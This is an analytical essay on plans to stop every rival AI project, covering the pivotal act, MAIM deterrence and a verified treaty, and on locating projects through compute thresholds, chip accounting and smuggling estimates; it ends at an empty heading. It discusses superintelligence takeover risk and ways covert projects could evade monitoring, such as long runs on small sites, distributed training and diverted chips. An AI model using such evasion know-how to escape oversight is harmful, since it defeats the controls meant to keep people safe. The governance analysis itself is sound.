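# Locating Every Rival AI Project as a Condition for Stopping Them All

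## Why a plan to stop all rival projects depends on finding them

Some proposals for preventing a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have one actor stop every other project in the world that could cause it. The actor might be the first company to reach a powerful system, a government, or a coalition of governments. The catastrophe is usually loss of human control to a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Most people who make these proposals also think that nobody yet knows how to align such a system, that is, how to make it pursue what its builders intend. On that view, a single careless project anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe. To stop its rivals, the actor therefore first has to gather enough intelligence to find them all and to have good grounds for believing that its list is complete.

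Outsiders can see mostly the hardware of an AI project. Developers produce a model by *training*, in which computers process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the model's *weights*, and anyone who obtains a copy of them has the model. *Inference* is running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Both training and inference run on AI *chips*, processors that do enormous amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), a type first designed for computer graphics. A *cluster* is a group of chips with fast connections between them, so they can share one computation. Analysts measure training runs in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit has the processing speed of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Searchers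 at least have something physical to look for, because frontier development takes thousands of AI chips, which are expensive and specialised (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

### A single act against everyone

The most demanding of these plans is the *pivotal act*: a single action, taken with the help of advanced AI, that lastingly prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he set out the argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as able as people across all kinds of thinking) will kill everyone. (The edition on the institute's own site, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, has "pivotal use" instead, with the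 same meaning.)

He argues that such an act is needed because time is limited. GPUs are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so he expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only delay this, unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide. He concludes that whoever has AGI while only one or a few actors have it must use it to do something very large. He denies that any weak and safely limited AI could do this.

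His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which he offers only as an illustration. He says he would not want anyone to do it, and calls it a mild overestimate of how much power a real pivotal act would take. The choice is also tactical, because every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will consider in public debate, and if challenged on this one, he can truthfully reply that he doesn't advocate it.

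He objects to actually doing it because the tiny machines he imagines would have to "hunt down all the GPUs" in an extremely complicated open environment, and aligning an AI to manage that would be needlessly hard. His example includes finding the chips as part of the act. Nobody tells the machines where the chips are, so the AI is assumed to be capable enough to locate them itself or to send out machines that search everywhere. That assumption is reasonable if the example is meant to convey how powerful the AI must be, but it doesn't help an actor whose AI is good at sabotage and mediocre at searching, because that actor needs to know where the chips are beforehand.

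*Pivotal Act Intentions*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a version of the plan without nanomachines, in which a development team with a safe AGI forcibly, even if nonviolently, shuts down all other AGI projects. The essay argues that the arguments for this plan are flawed and that the intention harms institutions that adopt it. The plan also depends on finding every rival project, because a team cannot shut down a project it has never heard of.

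Two kinds of error are possible in such a search. A *miss* is a real project that the search fails to flag, and a *false alarm* is an innocent site that it does flag. To see how little room a one-time act leaves for misses, suppose that twenty projects could build the dangerous system, and that the searcher has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. The chance of finding all twenty is then

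0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Suppose there are twenty rival projects. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, the searcher needs about a 99.7% chance of finding each one. Real projects also differ in how visible they are, and the chance of finding them all can't be higher than the chance of finding the best hidden one. If that chance is 50%, the chance of finding all twenty is at most 50%, however easy the other nineteen are to find.

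The surviving project is the one the searcher was worst at detecting, and its leaders have now been warned and its competitors are gone. Missing it is less serious if the actor can strike again, because the project may be discovered before it finishes. But the plan then becomes a large first strike followed by permanent monitoring of the whole world. Some such monitoring may be unavoidable anyway, because the people put out of work still know how to build AI, and a list of current projects won't include those started later.

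### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A different plan relies on fear of being stopped. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other, so its rivals would sabotage its project before it succeeded. Each state can foresee this, so none tries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting models to destroying data centres or the chip supply chain.

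Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, but threatens to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. They most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement.

A threat can work even if the search behind it is imperfect, because it acts on what a rival government expects. Say the government puts the chance that others will find and stop its secret project at *q*. It stands to lose *L* if they do and to gain *G* if they don't. It has reason to stay out as long as

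*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *G*.

With *q* at 0.8, that holds unless the gain is more than four times the loss. A searcher who finds four projects in five would be far from adequate for a one-time act against every project, but might still be good enough here. The searcher can also look more than once. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give an intelligence recursion months to years to reach superintelligence, so a project missed in spring may be found in autumn. They also expect few suspects, because frontier development currently needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily.

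The trouble is that *G* may be far more than four times *L* if the prize is permanent dominance. *L* may also be small. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his co-authors that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme others sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats are useful even against a state that races regardless, because it must spend on protection and shows its intentions by doing so. That seems a fair defence of MAIM as a way to slow a rival and see it more clearly. It is a much weaker defence of a plan that needs every project to stop, because the threat has no effect on a determined state whose project nobody has found.

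MAIM also has requirements that a one-time act can partly do without. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says its stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it, and critics doubt that states can observe one another's progress that well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack remains, which would be dangerously unstable. Relying on missiles would also make the search harder, because a strike requires a project's physical location, while a cyberattack may require only access to its network.

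### A verified agreement

Under the third plan, states agree to limits and check that the others keep them. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI have drafted such a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Any concentration of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

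This plan is also meant to apply worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries made a pact without global enforcement, the next closest actor would undermine it, probably within a couple of years. Yet the draft deliberately leaves a great many small clusters unrecorded, on the judgement that nobody can do anything terrible with sixteen chips. It would therefore not locate everyone who owns that many.

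Plan A, the recommendation set out in AI Futures Project's year-by-year scenario *AI 2040*, leaves more room for error. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% is the missing share, the chips whose location or owner the searcher cannot establish. The planners assume the worst case, in which China has hidden all of these chips and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that such a project would still need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage.

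The reason is relative size. For each hidden chip, about 65 are in audited buildings, and a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones, as Rodriguez and Cox put it in their summary of an interview about the plan. (They give a rounder figure of about 99% for the share of AI-relevant computing power in large data centres that states could declare.)

If 1.5% of a world stock of ten million H100-equivalents were missing, that would be 150,000 chips. Under Plan A, a project using them would be a slow competitor, and the signatories would have years to find the chips or get ahead. A one-time act to stop all rivals would fail completely if it missed these chips, because they are many times the thousands that frontier development takes, and whoever held them would have strong reason to hurry.

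The estimate of a decade calls for some caution, since *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about its model of covert projects and says that team members had different intuitions. The estimate also depends on the open projects continuing to improve, which Plan A allows up to a ceiling that both countries raise together. Under a halt that lasts for decades, as in the MIRI draft, the open projects would not improve, so a hidden project could overtake them more easily and the same missing share ought to be more dangerous. Alexander adds that such deals become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

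### What the searcher has to know

Finding a project means learning that it exists, where it is, who runs it, and how far along it is. A searcher can easily know one of these without the others. A defector may describe a secret programme without knowing where its machines are. A satellite image may show a data centre but not whose work it does, particularly if the owner rents out the computers. Sales records identify the buyer of a batch of chips, but the buyer may since have passed them on. Inspectors may know the operator and the address but not whether the chips are serving customers or training the next model, which is why Scher and colleagues begin their monitoring by distinguishing inference from training.

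Plans differ in how much they depend on knowing that a project exists, where it is, and how far it has progressed. An actor that plans to stop all its rivals in a single act must first know of every project. If it plans to use physical means, it must also know where each one is. Finding the building isn't enough, because a second copy of the weights can be stored elsewhere and the staff can start again, so the actor also needs to know who the staff are. The rivals' progress determines how long the actor can keep searching before it must act. *AGI Ruin* speaks of someone else destroying the world "in six months or three years", and the longer deadline would allow a much more extensive search.

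A government that relies on deterrence needs above all to know whom to threaten and how far each rival's research has progressed. If it misjudges when a rival is nearing the forbidden stage, it may attack a harmless programme or attack too late to achieve anything. Under an agreement, much of the information about owners and locations comes from the signatories' own reports. The remaining problem is narrower but harder, because inspectors must find undeclared sites, which are places holding AI chips that their operators have not reported or have disguised.

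### Acting on every chip without a list

An actor could try to do without a list by treating all chips alike, whoever owns them, for example by burning all GPUs. The actor would then not have to work out which owners are dangerous, but a huge number of harmless owners would lose their chips, including hospitals, film studios, weather services and everyone with a gaming computer. Of the four pieces of knowledge, the actor would no longer need "who" or "how far".

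A plan to destroy all AI chips would still depend on knowing where they are. It would have to reach chips in sealed and underground buildings, in warehouses, and in crates on their way to a buyer. An attack over computer networks would reach only the machines that connect to them, and a secret state project is likely to have machines that don't. The actor would also have to define which chips to destroy. General-purpose processors can do the same arithmetic more slowly, and designers who learned what feature marked a chip for destruction could try to build one without it. Unless the plan also covered the factories that make chips, the stock would start to grow again the following week.

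## Deciding which projects must be found

Universities, start-ups and hobbyists train thousands of AI models, and hardly any of these could cause a catastrophe. A searcher who wants a complete list of dangerous projects therefore has to choose a size below which projects can be ignored. That threshold should be the *required compute*, the total FLOP a project must use to reach the capability the searcher wants to prevent. Nobody knows that number for superintelligence. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have still had to set thresholds, which include 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft treaty, 10²⁵ in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53.

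### What the existing thresholds are for

The European figure determines which developers have extra obligations. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The European Commission says that the figure is meant to capture the most advanced models and that a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced ones. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes one such model,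 a protein model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP.

California's legislators set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model) as well as the original run. They wanted to regulate the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, according to the bill's preamble, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). They acknowledged there that models from those smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. Politics also shaped the threshold. An earlier version of the bill covered some models below it, but the sponsors dropped them in response to opposition, according to a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The governor had vetoed a stricter predecessor, which paired 10²⁶ with a training cost above $100 million (Assembly Committee on Privacy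 and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*).

Of the three figures, only the treaty's is meant to keep training below a dangerous scale, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what that scale is. They would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. So they picked a number below the level at which they expect danger from mid-2025 algorithms, with some allowance for better ones. Nobody can measure how far the figure is below the dangerous level, but between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025 without catastrophe.

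Other people with similar fears have proposed limits that differ by as much as a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and verification, four of which name a limit above which training would be illegal. Scher and colleagues set the lowest, at 10²⁴. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) suggests 10²⁵ as a first ceiling for experts to revise, and calls compute an indirect proxy for risk. Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and separately Anthony Aguirre, would ban training only above 10²⁷.

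*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) calls the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds arbitrary and scientifically ungrounded. That criticism is fair if the thresholds are supposed to mark danger, but weaker if they only determine who must file paperwork, since any threshold that covers the biggest developers would work for that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which led to SB 53, acknowledges that thresholds are imperfect because most risks vary continuously.

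A searcher who borrows a legal threshold also has to move it in the opposite direction from regulators. Regulators who want to cover only the leaders must raise the threshold as the leaders grow, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the European figure to 10²⁶ FLOP. The searcher has to lower it, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Heavy use of inference may reduce the necessary training further. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a system that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the threshold rules it reviews imposes duties based on inference.

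Uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous system requires makes the search uncertain too. If a searcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the required compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP, then even finding every project above that threshold leaves a 10% chance that a project below it could build the system.

### From FLOP to chips, megawatts and money

Nobody can see FLOP from outside a building, but the conversion into hardware is simple:

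chips = training compute ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed in use × duration).

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% use over 180 days (15.6 million seconds), it does about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the compute thresholds by that figure gives the number of chips needed, and each chip draws 1.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) prices an H100 at $25,000 and roughly doubles that to cover servers and networking.

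| Training compute | H100s for 180 days | Power | Hardware cost | H100s for 740 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 162,000 | 210 MW | $8.2 billion | 39,500 | 51 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 21 MW | $820 million | 4,000 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 2 MW | $82 million | 400 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 0.2 MW | $8 million | 40 | 0.05 MW |

These figures cover only the final run, so experiments and failed attempts add to the cost. A group that rents its chips pays less because it pays only for the hours it uses. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, so the $100 million threshold in California's vetoed bill corresponds to a rental price of about $1.40 per chip-hour.

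The published details of one training run allow a rough check of the formula. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,384 H100s, almost exactly the cluster in the 10²⁶ row. At 40% utilization, the formula estimates that this run would take 68 days. Rahman cites Meta's record of hardware failures over a 54-day stretch of the training, so the estimate is at least roughly right.

The table is only approximate, though. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50% utilization. Together these make each chip two and a half times as productive as in the table, so the 160 chips in the bottom row become about 65. On the same assumptions, 16 H100s take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one reason their draft sets the limit for unmonitored clusters at 16. Newer hardware also does the same work in less space. A single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia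 rack of 72 chips, is equivalent to about 164 H100s by the performance figures in Rahman. One rack could therefore do the 10²⁴ run in half a year, even on the table's more cautious assumptions.

A project's staff size can't be calculated from its FLOP. As order-of-magnitude guesses, a dozen capable engineers might manage a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, while a leading company's project employs hundreds of people or more. Much of the difference is work on data, experiments and products, some of which a secret project could skip. Koopmanschap and Barten make the more modest point that smaller facilities employ fewer people and attract less public attention.

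### How the frontier compares

Developers publish little about the compute behind their leading models, so any figure for 2026 is partly extrapolation. Rahman repeats estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. GPT-5 would have needed about 10,700 H100s and 14 MW for 180 days. Rahman also reports that spending on frontier training rises 3.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.37-fold. If both rates held, a comparable run a year after GPT-5 would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 51,000 H100s and 67 MW over the same 180 days.

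The largest sites have grown well past that. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, many of them publicly reported. A data centre with 100,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days and a 10²⁴ FLOP run in seven hours. A low threshold therefore adds many small sites to the search, and it also means that even a site whose location is well known could break the limit within hours.

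Smaller data centres are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think those with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They think it is unclear whether those with 1,000 can be found, and expect real difficulty below 100. By the table's figures, a search could probably find a six-month run at the Californian threshold but might not find one at the European threshold. A run at the treaty's own threshold would use few enough chips to fall near the bottom of their scale.

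### Fewer chips for longer

All of this assumes a 180-day run. In the formula, the number of chips needed is inversely proportional to the length of the run, so a 740-day run needs about a quarter of the chips and draws about a quarter of the power from the grid at any moment. The total electricity used stays the same, at about 91 gigawatt-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP.

There is a limit to how long anyone sensibly waits, since a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will overtake a run that drags on. Rahman takes the limit from a model by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues:

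*T* = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ),

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (in natural logarithms) of hardware performance per dollar, of software efficiency and of spending. At today's rates the answer is about four and a half months. If a treaty held growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, it would be 740 days. This is awkward for the treaty's inspectors. The better they succeed in slowing the field, the more worthwhile a long run on little hardware becomes, and the smaller the sites they have to look for.

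Long runs give the searcher more time. If there is a 2% chance each month of learning about a project, the chance is about 11% over six months and about 38% over two years. How much the extra time helps depends on the search method. If a site a quarter of the size is also a quarter as noticeable each month, its lower visibility roughly cancels the extra time. Satellite images help less with long runs, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that they reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A site at that limit could do about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days and 2 × 10²⁶ in 740 days.

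Whether someone reveals a project depends on how many people know about it and for how long, and only loosely on how many chips it uses. Rahman therefore expects whistleblower rewards and intelligence work to be more effective against longer operations. A prudent searcher would still set the size limit for sites by the longest run a rival might attempt, because a leak isn't guaranteed.

### What each kind of project leaves behind

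Companies are the easiest projects to list because they want customers, investors and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how Epoch AI catalogued large sites from public sources and confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Chip purchases and grid connections provide further evidence. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing threshold regime has an independent technical means of checking that a developer reported its compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run. A search is therefore likely to produce a good list of companies but little knowledge of their progress.

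State programmes can be worse on both counts. A government can keep a site out of public records, refuse flights over its territory, and control the utilities whose electricity records would reveal the site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat well-resourced states as the main threat to any agreement for reasons like these. A state programme still needs power, cooling and skilled people, some of whom may defect or confide in a foreign intelligence service. It also needs chips, and Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking these through their narrow supply chain to searching for a secret data centre.

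A dispersed group uses *distributed training*, in which hardware at several sites trains one model over a network. The table's megawatt figures are of little use for finding such a group, because no single building draws that much power. The chip count is more useful, because somebody has to buy all the hardware, and the total is larger than for a single cluster because Rahman finds distributed training less efficient. A searcher can look for purchases, payments and the people who install and maintain the machines, but must also show that the scattered hardware belongs to one project.

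Groups that build on existing models leave the fewest traces. They can start from stolen weights or from an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to copy, run and modify, so someone else has already done most of the computing. The law treats these groups unevenly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but finds no clear answer in Executive Order 14110, the former American rule that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission treats a group that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2,000 H100s running for 180 days.

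Scher and colleagues set a much lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the treaty. An unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could reach it in 180 days. A searcher would have few leads on a project that small except people who know about the work and, if anyone outside the group uses the finished model, its behaviour. Records of who downloaded the original weights would hardly narrow the search, since most people who download a published model have harmless plans for it.

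## Counting the world's AI chips and tracing where they went

Only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips, so a searcher can start at their factories and try to account for every chip that leaves, without needing a suspect first. Any project with hidden hardware must be running on some of the chips that remain unaccounted for.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows the method on a small scale. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by late 2025, and Nvidia's own check of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, but the subtraction doesn't show where they are. Some or all of them may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage.

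### From the factory to the owner

For the whole world, the sum is

missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped or unsold − chips matched to a known owner and site.

An advanced AI chip needs logic silicon to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to feed it data, and a packaging step that joins the two. For the leading American designs, TSMC in Taiwan makes the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). An investigator with those four companies' delivery records could estimate chip output separately from the logic, memory and packaging figures, then compare the three estimates.

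Records of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging would be the most useful, because these components and services go almost entirely into AI hardware. Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025 and 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. They used only about 11% of leading-edge logic wafers, most of which go into phones, PCs and other products, so unreported AI chips would be hard to notice in the logic figures. Even perfect delivery records leave some doubt about output, since some chips fail in manufacture. An investigator who assumes that 90% of chips work, when the true figure is 92%, will undercount output by about 2%.

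Outsiders don't have these records, so they work from company accounts. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each share by an estimated price for that model. The prices are uncertain, partly because some of the revenue pays for other parts of a server. Epoch's range for an H100 in 2024 is $25,000 to $32,000.

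Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is 460,000 too low, or about 1.15 million H100-equivalents if each Blackwell counts as 2.5, and the Hopper estimate is 300,000 too high. Even for Nvidia, whose sales Epoch knows best, Epoch's total is therefore about 850,000 H100-equivalents below the company's own.

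Losses are harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not explicitly account for chips that owners retire, because sales have grown so fast that old chips hardly affect the total. Anyone trying to locate every chip has to account for them, since an owner who retires a chip may sell it on. New chips can also be temporarily hard to trace. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, and chips can take weeks or months to get from a server assembler to a working data centre.

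The last step is to match chips with owners. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against their capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied that the portion of Meta's budget going to Nvidia had fallen during an AI building boom.

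Some owners disclose enough for a much better estimate. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. Epoch calculated from the growth over the previous year that each new GPU accounted for about 1,470 watts. It then used CoreWeave's later power figures, adjusted for newer chips, to estimate how many more GPUs the company had installed. The estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in rent in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

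### How much has no known owner

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That total follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which says Google had around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners together held 71%. The last row of the table is 20 million minus the other rows.

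| Holder, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | 90% interval, where Epoch gives one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | 14.2 million | 71% | |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | just over 1 million | 5% | |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% | 811,000–866,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 3% | 290,000–1.6 million |
| xAI | 550,000 | 3% | |
| No named owner | about 2.7 million | 14% | |

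Nvidia makes most of the hardware. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* credits it with 2.96 million of the roughly 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped in the last quarter of 2025. The rest included 976,000 from Google (whose chips are called TPUs), 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from the Chinese company Huawei.

The stock is much larger now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. Extending the figures for late 2025 at that rate gives a world stock of about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

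Most of the 2.7 million with no named owner are probably in ordinary commercial use. Epoch AI thinks that dozens of neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips, may hold the majority, and that many of the rest belong to projects backed by governments outside the United States. Including the smuggled chips, about 17% of the stock has no publicly known owner.

Much less is known about where the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covered less than half of the world's stock in early 2026. The American government could locate far more of the chips by asking Google and Microsoft, which know where their own are, but a company that wanted to stop its competitors could not expect the same help.

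Whole AI projects are small compared with these totals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 996,000 and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 615,000. A 5% error in a world total of 20 million would be a million H100-equivalents, more than either Meta's lab or SpaceXAI was using. The 90% interval for Google's TPUs alone, 3.1 to 4.5 million, spans 1.4 million, which is more than Anthropic was using.

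Subtracting the chips located from the estimated world total gives the number missing, so a small percentage error in the total can become a large one in the result. Suppose that inspectors have located exactly 19 million H100-equivalents and believe that the world has 20 million, give or take 5%. The number missing could then be anything from zero to 2 million. A 180-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 16,000 H100s, which is only 0.08% of 20 million. Inspectors would need serial numbers to detect a discrepancy of that size, because an estimate based on revenue and average prices is too imprecise.

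### Chips smuggled into China

Researchers have studied China's part of the missing share most closely. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist collected early evidence from six news outlets in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They describe one smuggler's reported order for servers with 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and the arrest in Singapore of three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. They estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS's figures count chips of all types equally).

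Epoch's more recent estimate covers everything up to the end of 2025 and combines two lines of evidence. The first is diversion, meaning how chips leave legitimate supply chains. Epoch listed the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the missing Megaspeed chips would add 111,000.

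Epoch then adjusts for allegations that may be false, chips that may never have reached China, and undetected smuggling. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of the Megaspeed chips. A rough calculation using the midpoints of these ranges gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. If investigators have detected a quarter of all diversion, which is Epoch's median assumption, the true total is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

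Almost all the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. At 80% detection the hand calculation gives 190,000, and at 10% it gives 1.5 million, which nearly reproduces Epoch's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch took its median partly from detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), arguing that catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. (Epoch gives the upper end as 80% in one place and 60% in another.)

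The second line of evidence is the resale market for banned chips inside China. Selling them there is legal, so dealers advertise, and reporters can count the dealers. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and the *New York Times* nearly 100. Following CNAS, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and mostly uses a range of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer per year. It then scales up the result because it assumes that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

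Both methods estimate the same total, because every smuggled chip must leave a supply chain and reach a buyer. Epoch repeatedly draws a value from each distribution and takes a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion estimate because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

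Averaging also makes the combined interval narrower than either original, which is justified only if their errors are largely independent. The errors aren't entirely independent, because several cases appear on both lists and both lists depend on what journalists managed to find, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the interval. The rough agreement with an earlier estimate of 452,000 by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, is weaker support than it seems, because ChinaTalk's estimate and half of Epoch's calculation both build on the CNAS model.

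Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the whole gap were AI servers at Supermicro's prices, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents on that one route. Purchasing records show far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of larger contracts between July 2025 and January 2026.

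The smuggled total is about as much as SpaceXAI was using, but the press reports describe many buyers, whose orders mostly ran from dozens of chips to a few thousand. That is some evidence against one giant secret project, but it does little to rule out smaller ones, because the servers in the Supermicro case alone could supply eight separate runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A government planning to divert chips for a secret programme might also avoid the open market.

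### Hardware and users outside the count

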